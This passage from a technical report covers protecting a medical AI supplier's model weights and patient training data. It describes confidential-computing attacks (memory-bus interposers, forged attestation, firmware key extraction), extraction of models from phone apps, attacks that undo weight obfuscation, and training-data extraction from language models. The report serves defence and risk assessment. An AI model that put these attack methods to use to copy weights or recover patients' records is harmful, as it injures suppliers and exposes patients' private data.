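An attacker who can only recognise repeated ciphertexts cannot read the weights directly. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so at one byte per weight each block holds 16 weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for a dictionary matching ciphertexts to weights. Less direct methods may work, since the site Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels.

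Keys are an easier target. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from the protected memory of one machine in Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the network's master key without needing to forge an attestation. The hospital's equivalent is the private half of the transport key, which protects the model key on its way from the supplier. An attacker who recovered that private key might be able to decrypt a recording of the exchange.

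Forged attestation is worse for the supplier because the hospital wouldn't have to attack the machine that runs the model. It could use a key from one compromised server to sign a report describing the approved image, then send it from an unprotected computer. The supplier's key service would send the model key and log a normal start. The hospital could then decrypt the 70 GB file and keep a copy.

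### Cheaper devices, and attacks that need none

Researchers have published several other attacks since September 2025. The first four in the table need a device on the memory bus, and the last three use only software.

| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | Reads protected memory? | Forges attestation? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Device that records traffic | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Yes, by matching ciphertexts | Yes | None |
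| Battering RAM (2025) | Device that redirects addresses | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Yes on Intel; on AMD, corrupts or replays memory | Yes on Intel | None for the affected Intel chips |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Device that records traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Yes, by matching ciphertexts | Yes on Intel | None |
| DDRop (2026) | Device that drops writes, installed in one brief visit | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Yes on TDX in its default mode | Yes on TDX | None |
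| Milan key extraction (2026) | Administrator who can replace firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | Not directly | Yes, for any firmware version | None planned |
| Fabricked (2026) | Host with malicious motherboard firmware | AMD Zen 5, probably also Zen 3 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Firmware update |
| StackWarp (2026) | Host administrator | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Exposes secrets by diverting programs inside the virtual machine | Not shown | Microcode update |

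WireTap uses the same dictionary method as TEE.fail, but on DDR4, the older generation of memory. It obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes, and used a forged attestation to join Secret's test network and receive its secret seed. Battering RAM needs a cheaper device, which KU Leuven, the university of several of the researchers, prices at under 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Intel confirms that this gave the researchers full read and write access to memory protected by SGX.

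DDR5 blocks the redirection trick, which kept active attacks off current servers until September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) then described a device, built from $159 in parts, that drops chosen writes to DDR5 memory. The processor later reads the old data and accepts it, because the data still decrypts correctly and server TEEs do not check that memory is current. After one short visit to install the device, the attacker can do the rest in software.

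On Intel TDX in its default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a running virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and put the original data back. The machine's attestation did not change. A hospital could therefore start the supplier's approved image, wait for it to receive the key, and then read its memory. TDX's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents this, but an attacker can still make their own virtual machine attest as the approved one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

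### The Milan attack

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that does not require opening the server. It affects Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the motherboard's firmware, which an administrator can do remotely through the server's management controller.

AMD's design should stop a machine with old, flawed firmware from passing as an updated one. Each chip has a root secret *S*₂₅₅, and each older version's secret is a hash of the next one up: *S*₍ᵢ₋₁₎ = H(*S*ᵢ). Version 20 firmware can compute version 19's secret by hashing its own once, but version 19 cannot reverse the hash to get version 20's. Each version's signing key comes from its own secret, so an old version cannot sign as a new one.

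Shen and Qin extracted the root secret itself, from which anyone can compute the keys for every version. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses holding the root secret but had not properly blocked writes, which was enough to recover it. On Milan, a forged report can therefore state any firmware version, so the supplier's rule requiring version 1.55 or later gives no protection.

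AMD replied in April 2026 that its internal expert saw no need for action, since the attack begins by exploiting a flaw already disclosed. This is unconvincing because AMD responded to the earlier flaw by letting customers check the firmware version through attestation, and Shen and Qin can forge that version.

AMD did fix the other two software attacks. Fabricked lets a malicious host read a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation, with a 100% success rate, and AMD's advisory lists firmware updates (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). For StackWarp, AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025. One of its discoverers also advises operators of especially sensitive virtual machines to consider temporarily disabling hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one processor core (The Hacker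 News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026)).

### What the chip makers reply

Intel and AMD accept that the bus attacks work but do not consider them failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the position Intel took on WireTap and Battering RAM, which was that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. Both companies took the same view of DDRop.

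The companies published these limits years before the attacks, so a supplier can hardly claim they misled it. But the exclusion limits what an "up to date" result shows. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the encryption engine. A server can therefore have every available patch and report the highest status while still being vulnerable to an attack that uses a $159 device.

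Intel recommends cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode exists only on newer processors that use DDR5, which the original Battering RAM device cannot attack. It is still worth switching on because it limits DDRop.

The vendors' exclusion matters less in a large cloud. The Ritual engineer argues that an interposer attack there is hard to hide, because someone has to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, fit it to a live system and retrieve the data. At the hospital, one technician with a key to the server room might be enough, and management might be giving the order. Most hospitals don't want to steal a model, and few employ people who could carry out these attacks. But the DDRop team has published its designs and code, so the skill required will probably fall, and the supplier has to consider the risk at 40 hospitals.

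### Proving where a machine is and who is responsible for it

Most proposed remedies accept that the hardware is vulnerable and try to show that it is somewhere safe. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Their design adds a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. The verifier checks that both signatures describe the same machine. The researchers built a prototype for Intel TDX on Google's cloud, but AMD's SEV-SNP currently lacks some of the measurements the design needs.

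A simpler approach is to keep a list of approved machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest sending secrets only to particular processors known to be in secure places. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of the same name, is building a shared register of such machines. At present, people must go and confirm that a provider controls the hardware. The Ritual engineer doubts that this can scale, and the alliance's planned continuous monitoring is not yet in use.

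Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets an organisation endorse its own machines. The organisation signs the unique chip ID of each machine's processor, and the verifier compares the signed ID with the one in the attestation evidence. In tests on Intel's TEEs, this added about 5 milliseconds. The comparison also detects reports forged with a key stolen from another machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from.

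Intel is developing a similar system, in which a signed statement names a platform's owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). On Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for extracting the identities that owners will sign (*Platform Ownership Endorsements*). AMD has an equivalent, but Sakurai reads AMD's documents as limiting it to cloud providers.

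The supplier should use one of these methods, because without a list its key service might accept a report from a compromised server anywhere. A list also helps against a newer attack, which diverts a connection from an attested server to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Sakurai argues that checking who manages the machine reduces this risk, because the connection can then reach only machines in guarded places.

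### What works when the customer holds the machine

None of these methods protects the supplier from the hospital itself. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data centre is a disinterested third party with more to lose than gain from an attack. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the endorsing organisation's machines. An endorsement signed by the hospital would correctly confirm that the hospital has possession of the server, but that possession is the source of the supplier's risk.

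Third-party ownership doesn't guarantee that the hardware is secure either. In an arrangement like Amazon's AI Factory, AWS, as the operator, could endorse the servers, but they would still be in the customer's building. The supplier therefore needs evidence about who can physically access the hardware, regardless of who owns it.

New memory encryption would address the cause if it produced a different ciphertext for every write, to defeat dictionaries, and checked that the data is the latest version, to defeat redirection and dropped writes. PC versions of SGX resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued them, partly because of their performance. Chuang and colleagues say that protecting a terabyte of memory this way still needs research, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for it. A machine the hospital buys today will not gain this protection later.

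For now, the best remedy is to change who holds the machine. The supplier could place the server in an independent data centre near the hospital, in a locked cage that neither side's staff can enter alone. Proof of location would then be meaningful, because a third party would run the data centre. The drawback is that patients' records would leave the building, although they would stay encrypted outside the TEE.

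If the hospital insists on its own server room, the supplier can ask for a sealed cabinet, cameras that send footage to the supplier, and unannounced inspections. These measures make an attack easier to discover and harder to deny, but they cannot stop someone who needs only a few minutes. The supplier should therefore send only a model that it could tolerate the hospital taking.

### A checklist for a proposed site

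An assessor should get the evidence from the actual server and room, since a vendor's certificate for the product does not cover either.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | What to do if the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the server without the supplier knowing? | Names, door logs, camera coverage, and who controls the recordings | If the customer can, assume that a determined customer can get the weights |
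| Which processor and memory does it have? | Attestation certificates and a physical inspection | Refuse AMD Milan, and any server that uses DDR4 |
| Does it have the fixes for Fabricked and StackWarp? | Firmware and microcode versions in a fresh attestation | Withhold the key until it does |
| Is hyperthreading off on an AMD host? | The setting, checked on the running machine | Turn it off, at least until the patches are in place |
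| On Intel, is cryptographic integrity on? | The memory-protection setting, checked on the running machine | Turn it on, but do not count on it to stop forged attestation |
| Does the key service accept only listed chips? | A test from a sound machine that is not on the list | Do not send the real key |
| Who confirms that the machine is in a guarded place? | A signed endorsement, and what the signer would lose by lying | Ignore an endorsement signed by the party it should protect against |
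| Could someone have tampered with it before or after installation? | Sealed delivery, and inspection of the memory modules by someone the supplier trusts | Replace the suspect parts and inspect again before releasing a key |
| Can the supplier strike one machine off the list quickly? | A timed drill | Set up its own revocation list, since waiting for the chip maker may take longer |
| Would a leaked copy cause serious harm? | The supplier's own assessment, with the safeguards removed | Keep the model off any site where the customer can reach the hardware |

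## Protecting models on phones, laptops and embedded devices

The supplier's phone app fails the last test on that checklist because every patient who installs it holds the hardware. So far, the supplier has had to treat the 1.5 GB model inside the app as public. It could relax that rule if extracting models from apps proved rare and difficult, or if phones had a TEE that could keep the weights secret without making the model too slow to use.

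### Models that anyone can copy out of an app

Anyone can download a phone app and unpack its files. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 602 of these (41%), the model file was unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy it.

The other apps encrypted their models but had to decrypt them before use. Sun and colleagues ran a sample of these apps on their own devices and used Frida, a tool that inserts code into a running program, to copy the decrypted models out of memory. They got 29 models to run and extracted 18 of them, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). They could not start another 53, often because the app demanded a local phone number or bank account, so the overall extraction rate for encrypted models is uncertain.

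The weakness extends well beyond those 18, because developers buy models from the same few companies. The same models, with the same protection, turned up in 347 apps. Extra layers of encryption did not protect one loan app, which encrypted each model, packed the results into an archive and encrypted that too. Sun and colleagues still found readable copies in memory.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, repeated the search on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, or about 3,000 after removing duplicates. They could extract 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, directly from the package. These are shares of models, while the earlier 41% is a share of apps, so comparing the two studies does not show a trend. Within their own sample, though, they found that the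 share of extractable models was still rising.

They were much less successful at extracting models from memory. They tried Sun and colleagues' tool on ten randomly chosen encrypted models and did not obtain a single complete model. Some apps blocked the inserted code, others required accounts, and the tool could not always tell where in memory a model began and ended. Encryption therefore seems to stop people from collecting models in bulk, but it gives less protection against someone who wants one particular model and is willing to adapt the tools to it.

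### Apple's and Google's own models

Apple designs the whole phone but still leaves some of its models readable. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, a security analysis from November 2026, examined 1,137 model files and related items across Apple's systems and reported that 368 of them expose learned weights with no encryption or scrambling that its analyser recognised. Nayan and colleagues note that Apple does offer AES encryption to developers who use Core ML, its software for running models on a device.

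Apple may have decided that these models were not worth encrypting. The readable weights total only about 370 megabytes, and one of the models predicts whether a user will engage with a widget, so a rival would gain little from a copy. Alteration is more of a concern. On a test device, changing 16 bytes in one weight file flipped the model's prediction for seven of eight test inputs.

The model in Google's SafetyCore, an Android component that helps apps detect unwanted content, could also be extracted. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered it by examining stored files, without running anything. The paper explains that encryption would only have delayed the attack, because most of the software that runs models on phones is open source. An attacker with full privileges on their own phone can therefore find the function that loads a model and copy whatever passes through it, even if the app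 downloads the model afresh each time and never saves it.

The supplier should still encrypt its model file, since this takes little effort and keeps the model out of bulk collections. But it would take only one patient with the right skills to extract the model.

### Reading weights from a chip's radiation

An attacker who cannot read the file or the memory can try to infer a model's weights from the weak radio signals a processor gives off, which vary with the numbers it is handling. Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret 8-bit weight, which has 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker calculates the products and how strong a signal each should cause, then checks which set of predictions best fits the recordings. Repeating this one weight at a time keeps each search small, but a large model has a great many weights.

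Nayan and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind. CSI NN combined timing with electromagnetic signals to recover the structure and weights of simple and convolutional networks (the kind most used for images). DeepEM also used electromagnetic signals, but estimated the weights by training a copy on carefully chosen queries. Such copies can be very accurate, but the attacker has to measure a device while it runs the model, so the method does not scale to thousands of different models.

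Laboratory results may also overstate how well these attacks work. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024) tested common methods on a modern commercial accelerator and found practical limitations. Extracting a language model with 3 billion weights is far easier with Frida. Measuring radiation is a more realistic threat to a small classifier in a sensor, where the attacker has fewer weights to recover and may have no other way to get them. One successful measurement can expose the model on every sensor of that type.

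### Why a phone's TEE has trouble holding a whole model

Most phones have a TEE called TrustZone, made by the chip designer Arm. It divides the phone into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which has its own small operating system. Frida could not reach a model that ran entirely in the secure world. But phone makers designed that world for small jobs such as storing keys, and it lacks two things a language model needs.

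The first problem is memory. Phones usually set aside secure memory when they start, and ordinary apps can't use it afterwards. At one byte per weight, the 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B need about 8 GB, and ordinary smartphones have at most 24 GB in total. The phone could instead lend memory to the secure world only when someone asks a question. But TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken stretches of memory, so the phone would first have to move other data out of the way. It would then have to read and decrypt the weights. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured a total delay of 11.6 seconds on a development board, including the time to start the software.

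The second is speed. A phone's neural processing unit (NPU), the chip that makes language models fast enough to use, usually belongs to the normal world. Without the NPU, the board took 164 seconds just to read a 512-token prompt.

Wang and colleagues then built a system that largely overcomes both problems. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so their software can fetch and decrypt the weights for later layers while the processor works on earlier ones. The system also switches the NPU between the two worlds. A driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world starts the protected jobs, while the full driver of roughly 60,000 lines stays outside it and handles scheduling and power.

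With this system, the board ran models as large as Llama-3-8B inside TrustZone. The first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average than without protection, depending on the model and the test, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The supplier's phone model is less than a fifth the size of Llama-3-8B, so it should fit comfortably.

The design requires changes to the phone's secure operating system and its kernel, which a phone maker can make but an app maker cannot. TrustZone also leaves memory unencrypted, and Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on that memory. A patient has the physical access needed for such an attack, but would also need laboratory skills.

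### Splitting the model between two chips

Partitioned inference is the more common response to a small TEE. Multiplying by weight matrices takes most of the computing, so the TEE does only the lighter operations in between and sends the multiplications to the phone's ordinary graphics chip or NPU, which an attacker may be watching.

Masking can hide the user's input from that chip. For example, a layer might have the weights *W* = [[2, 1], [0, 3]] and the input *x* = (1, 2).

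1. The TEE picks a random mask, *r* = (5, 7), and sends *x* + *r* = (6, 9) to the ordinary chip.
2. The chip computes *W*(*x* + *r*) = (2 × 6 + 1 × 9, 0 × 6 + 3 × 9) = (21, 27) and returns it.
3. The TEE subtracts *Wr* = (17, 21), which it worked out earlier while the phone was idle, and gets *Wx* = (4, 6).

The chip cannot work out *x* from (6, 9) because it does not have *r*. The TEE needs a new mask for each input, because two inputs with the same mask would reveal the difference between them. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Slalom, an early system of this type, ran an image classifier 14 times slower than an unprotected phone would. Much of the delay in such systems comes from passing data between the TEE and the chip at every layer.

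Masking the input protects the user's data but not the supplier's *W*, which the chip needs for the multiplication. The supplier therefore has to disguise *W* as well, in a way the TEE can reverse with little computation.

### Four cheap disguises and one expensive one

The table applies five disguises to the same *W* and *x*. To keep the arithmetic short, it leaves the input unmasked.

| Disguise | Weights the chip holds | Chip's result | How the TEE gets (4, 6) |
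|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation: swap the rows | [[0, 3], [2, 1]] | (6, 4) | Swaps the two numbers |
| Scaling: multiply the rows by 10 and −2 | [[20, 10], [0, −6]] | (40, −12) | Divides by 10 and −2 |
| Sparse noise: add 4 to one weight | [[2, 5], [0, 3]] | (12, 6) | Subtracts 4 × 2 from the first number |
| Low-rank noise: add [[3, −1], [6, −2]] | [[5, 0], [6, 1]] | (5, 8) | Subtracts (1, 2) |
| Full noise: add [[3, −4], [1, 2]] | [[5, −3], [1, 5]] | (−1, 11) | Subtracts (−5, 5) |

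Full noise is the safest because it leaves no pattern, but the TEE then has to multiply the noise matrix by *x*, which is as much work as computing *Wx* itself. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 16.8 million multiplications.

Low-rank noise avoids most of this work. The second row of [[3, −1], [6, −2]] is twice the first, so the TEE only has to compute 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 and multiply the result by (1, 2). For the larger matrix, this method takes 8,192 multiplications. However, the noise is much more regular.

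*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that several published schemes disguise their weight matrices with combinations of the first four methods, although each scheme has its own name and security argument. A weakness common to those four methods could therefore undermine all of these schemes.

### How a public model helps to undo the disguise

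Most companies fine-tune a public language model on their own data instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker can download the same public model and use it as a guide to the company's weights.

Suppose the supplier's *W* began as the public matrix [[2.1, 0.9], [0.1, 2.9]]. The supplier has scaled and swapped the rows of *W*, so the attacker finds (0, −6) and (20, 10) on the chip, which at first look nothing like the public weights. Scaling a row changes only its length and perhaps its sign, and swapping rows changes only their order, so each row still points in its old direction or the opposite one.

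The attacker compares the rows' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and −1 for rows that point in opposite directions. The row (20, 10) scores 0.998 against the first public row and 0.48 against the second, so it must correspond to the first. The row (0, −6) scores −0.999 against the second public row, so it must correspond to the second with its sign reversed. Scaling both rows to the lengths of their public counterparts and reversing the second row's sign gives (2.04, 1.02) and (0, 2.90). The supplier's real rows are (2, 1) and (0, 3).

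A real row contains thousands of numbers, so a false match is very unlikely. The remaining errors are small enough that the attacker can repair them by retraining on a few of the model's own answers.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) used public models to attack the split designs of its time. It also proposed an alternative, TEESlice, in which the owner trains the model so that its private knowledge sits in small slices inside the TEE and only parts that reveal nothing private run outside. Wang and colleagues object that this forces the owner to modify the model. *Game of Arrows* (2025) then used the directions of the weights to attack permutation and scaling. It proposed its own defence, ArrowCloak, which was meant to hide those directions, but Mao and colleagues put its delay at roughly 1.5 times that of TSQP, a rival scheme.

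ArrowCloak did not last long. In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues published an attack called Collapse, which works against ArrowCloak, TSQP and a third scheme, LoRO. Many of these systems change the disguise every few rounds so that an attacker cannot study one version for long. Collapse benefits from the changes, because the real weights stay the same underneath. The attacker does the following:

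1. Record several disguised versions and put their rows or columns in the same order.
2. Compare the versions to find the low-rank noise and the places where sparse noise has changed a weight.
3. Retrain the result on answers from the protected model, typically fewer than 1% as many examples as the owner used for training.

Zhou and colleagues also offer two new disguises, which mix columns with each other and scramble rows and columns together. On four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, these reduced the stolen copy's accuracy, on average, to about what an attacker could achieve with queries alone. But they tested the new disguises only against the existing Collapse attack, not a version adapted to them, and they do not claim general security. Earlier schemes were broken quickly, so a supplier should wait until someone else has attacked the new disguises before relying on them.

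### Amulet's disguise for the whole model

Amulet, a system by Mao and colleagues, avoids the overhead of strong disguises by applying them only once. It multiplies each weight matrix *W* on both sides by random matrices, so the ordinary chip holds *PWQ* instead of *W*. If *P* and *Q* are both [[1, 1], [1, 2]], the chip in the example holds [[6, 10], [9, 16]], and neither row points in the same direction as a public row. The TEE sends *Q*⁻¹*x* = (0, 1), the chip returns (10, 16), and the TEE multiplies by *P*⁻¹ to get (4, 6) again.

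Doing this at every layer would be slow, so Amulet keeps the disguise in place throughout the network, including the operations between the matrix multiplications, which need a special construction. The TEE disguises the model in advance and handles only the input and final output of each query, whereas most rival designs exchange data with it at every layer.

A model protected by Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE. Accuracy was almost unchanged. If the supplier's model wrote 20 tokens a second without protection, it would write about 4 to 7 at that slowdown, which some patients would accept. However, the test models ranged from a small image classifier to GPT-2, and even the largest version of GPT-2 has half as many weights as the supplier's model.

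Mao and colleagues prove mathematically that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights, so Amulet's security is better supported than that of schemes whose designers only tried a few attacks. The proof does not cover what an attacker can learn from the model's answers. For classifiers, Amulet reduces this leak by returning only the final label, without the scores behind it. But a language model has to return its text, which is enough for distillation.

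### MirageNet's decoys for image models

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights called kernels across an image. It splits each kernel into pieces. In a simplified case with two weights, the kernel (5, 1) becomes the sum of a leftover piece (3, −1) and half of a shared piece (4, 4). The ordinary chip applies both pieces to the image and returns two results. The TEE adds half of the second result to the first, which gives the original kernel's output because convolution is linear.

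The chip also receives decoy pieces that play no part in the answer, and all the pieces are shuffled. Only the TEE has the coefficients and the correct order, so it stores very little. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the original model's, and say that the best existing attacks do no better than random guessing against the scheme. Their speed figure is less dependable, because the abstract gives a 16% cut in overhead next to a leftover drafting note to fill in the actual value.

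The efficient version has a possible weakness. To save work, it subtracts the same mixture of shared pieces from every kernel in a layer. If an attacker subtracts one leftover piece from another, that mixture cancels out and the difference between the two original kernels remains. Shuffling makes it harder to tell which kernels they are, but a public model could help the attacker identify them too. An app supplier should ask for a test of this weakness before adopting the scheme.

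### VECODI on microcontrollers

A heart monitor or a factory sensor may contain only a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip. Its secure memory holds tens of kilobytes, too little for even a compact model. Earlier split designs also put the software that runs the model into the secure world, where a bug could expose the device's keys.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) runs both the model and the inference software outside the secure world, in a third zone in ordinary memory. Secure code isolates this zone from the rest of the device. Code in the zone can read the weights and the sensor but cannot access the secure world, so a bug in the inference software does not put the keys at risk. The model runs undisguised in this zone, so it needs no noise, scaling or retraining.

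On a development board, the design had 95.64% less code in the secure world than earlier TEE-based solutions, and it added 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to each run. The model's owner can also limit how many queries a customer makes, and so how much the customer can learn from the answers. Kiri and colleagues leave the owner to choose the limit.

VECODI protects the weights from someone who copies the device's flash memory, but not from someone who measures the device's electromagnetic radiation or disturbs its power supply to cause errors. This is a serious gap for cheap sensors, because an attacker can buy several and experiment on them.

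| Design | Where the weights are during use | Secure memory needed | Slowdown | Largest or typical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | In the TEE | About 8 GB for Llama-3-8B, borrowed as needed | 5.2% to 28.3% for the first token, 1.3% to 4.9% after that | Llama-3-8B |
| Amulet | Disguised, in ordinary memory | Room for inputs, outputs and masks | 2.8 to 4.8 times unprotected latency | GPT-2 |
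| MirageNet | In pieces, in ordinary memory | Coefficients, kernel order and noise corrections | No dependable figure | Convolutional networks |
| VECODI | In a closed-off part of ordinary memory | None for the model | 0.07% | Image classifier on a microcontroller |

All four need support from the TEE, and setting that up takes more work than one would expect from the speed figures. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of ShadowNet, an earlier split design with public code, using a simulated TEE. They first had to prepare the model, choose a disguise, split the layers, generate the protected weights and write two programs. They did not get as far as testing ShadowNet on models from real apps.

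### Which layers of a language model to hide

If only part of a model fits in protected memory, the owner has to choose which part. Earlier work on small models protected the last layer, which produces the answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* that this does not work for large language models. An attacker can query the model, record its answers and use them to train a replacement for the protected layer, producing a functionally equivalent copy of the model.

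Hiding the same number of layers at the bottom, where the text enters, gave stronger protection, probably because every later layer depends on what the first ones produce, so small errors in a substitute grow as they pass through the model. The advantage holds only for layers below a certain transition point. Huang and colleagues tested five models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights and provided a quick way to estimate how many layers to hide. In an earlier version of the work, *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path*, hiding a few bottom layers protected against distillation about as well as hiding the whole model.

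The study focused on models running on customers' own servers, where a hospital, for example, might want to fine-tune the open layers on its letters. Hiding more layers leaves less for the hospital to adjust. But for a given number of hidden layers, it could customise the model about as well whether the bottom or top layers were hidden.

The idea also suits phones. If the supplier's 1.5 GB model had 30 layers of equal size, three of them would take up 150 MB, which is much more reasonable to keep in secure memory than the whole file. Each token would also pass from the TEE to the ordinary chip only once on its way up through the layers. However, an attacker could read the other 27 layers. If the supplier had fine-tuned a public model, the attacker could replace the hidden layers with the public model's bottom layers and retrain from there. The supplier should try this attack before relying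 on the method and, if it succeeds, hide the layers that fine-tuning changed most.

### Attacks that nobody is defending against

Most of these designs are meant only to stop people from copying weights. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that defences in general tend to have the same focus. About a third of the attack papers in the review concern adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer, but none of the defence papers address them.

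The number of papers on a threat does not show how dangerous it is, and the review covers only work on models running on devices. Researchers have studied adversarial inputs extensively elsewhere, and some of their defences would work on a phone. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, add that many attacks on phone models assume an attacker with unusually good access. Even so, they judge that existing defences give only partial protection and reduce speed and ease of use.

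A stolen copy of a model makes adversarial inputs much easier to find. Sun and colleagues found 81 apps containing the same model, which checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. Someone with a copy can test altered videos on their own computer, unobserved and with no limit on attempts, until one passes. That video may then work against all 81 apps.

Someone who extracts the supplier's model could search in the same way for wordings that make it recommend a dangerous dose, and publish them as helpful questions for patients to ask. Encrypting the next version of the file would not stop the wordings from working, because they are inputs to the model. The supplier has to run the same search before release, with full access to the weights, and retrain the model on the wordings it finds.

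## Keeping personal and training data confidential across locations

Anyone who copies the supplier's model may also get some of its training text. If the supplier trained it on real discharge letters, a leaked copy could harm patients as well as the supplier's sales. Patients' data can also leak through the intermediate values that a phone sends to a server, the updates that hospitals exchange when they train a model together, and the indexes and logs that build up around a model in use.

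### Text that stays in the weights

Training makes a model assign a higher probability to each next token of its training text. Most passages affect the model only in a general way, but it can learn some so thoroughly that it repeats them word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) distinguishes extraction, getting training text out in the model's answers, from memorisation, which covers any training text someone could reconstruct by examining the model in any way. Extracting a passage therefore proves that the model memorised it, but a failed attempt does little to rule that out.

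The usual test for memorization is to give the model the first part of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the rest exactly. A more precise test measures the probability of that exact continuation. If the probability is 1%, a customer who sees only the model's answers would have to ask 100 times for a 63% chance of seeing the continuation at least once. Someone with the weights can calculate the probability by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the continuation's tokens.

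White-box access strengthens membership inference in the same way. In this attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Learning that it was can be damaging in itself if all the records came from, say, an HIV clinic. A high probability is weak evidence because stock phrases are probable anyway, so the attacker compares the model with the public model it was built on. If the supplier's model gives each token of a ten-token phrase a probability of 0.9, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the public model gives each token 0.3, the phrase has a probability of only about 0.0006%. The supplier's training letters therefore probably contained the phrase, though perhaps in another patient's letter.

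*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a definition that addresses this last doubt. A record's counterfactual memorisation is the model's average performance on it when the training set includes the record, minus the average when it does not. Measuring this takes many training runs, which the supplier can do for a small add-on but an attacker usually cannot, because the attacker lacks the other letters.

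Two papers show how having a model's weights helps an attacker extract its training data. Late in training, chat models learn from examples in a fixed template, with special markers around each turn. A hosted service normally inserts those markers itself, but someone with the weights controls how text becomes tokens. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) used this control in a simple attack that made open-weight models repeat many training prompts. It also concludes that a model distilled from another is probably trained in part on that model's original data, so patients' text could spread to models the supplier has never seen. Many earlier attacks needed a sample of the training data to start from, but the attack in *Retracing the Past* (2025) does not. It uses white-box access to search for prompts that make a model emit training text. The paper counts a passage as memorised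 if at least 50 tokens in a row match.

The supplier should run such attacks on its own model before release. It should also plant invented records, called canaries, in the training letters. Suppose one canary gives a made-up patient a random six-digit number. After training, the supplier ranks all million possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the true number comes first, the model has leaked log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If it comes 500,000th, the leak is 1 bit, which is what chance would produce.

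The supplier has to act before or during training. It can remove names and duplicate letters, train for fewer passes, or keep the letters out of training and let the model look them up in an index that the hospital holds. It should check unusual letters most carefully, because models disproportionately memorise rare or oddly formatted text, according to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025). A letter about a patient with a rare disease is easier to extract, and the patient is easier to recognise from it.

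### When a model counts as personal data

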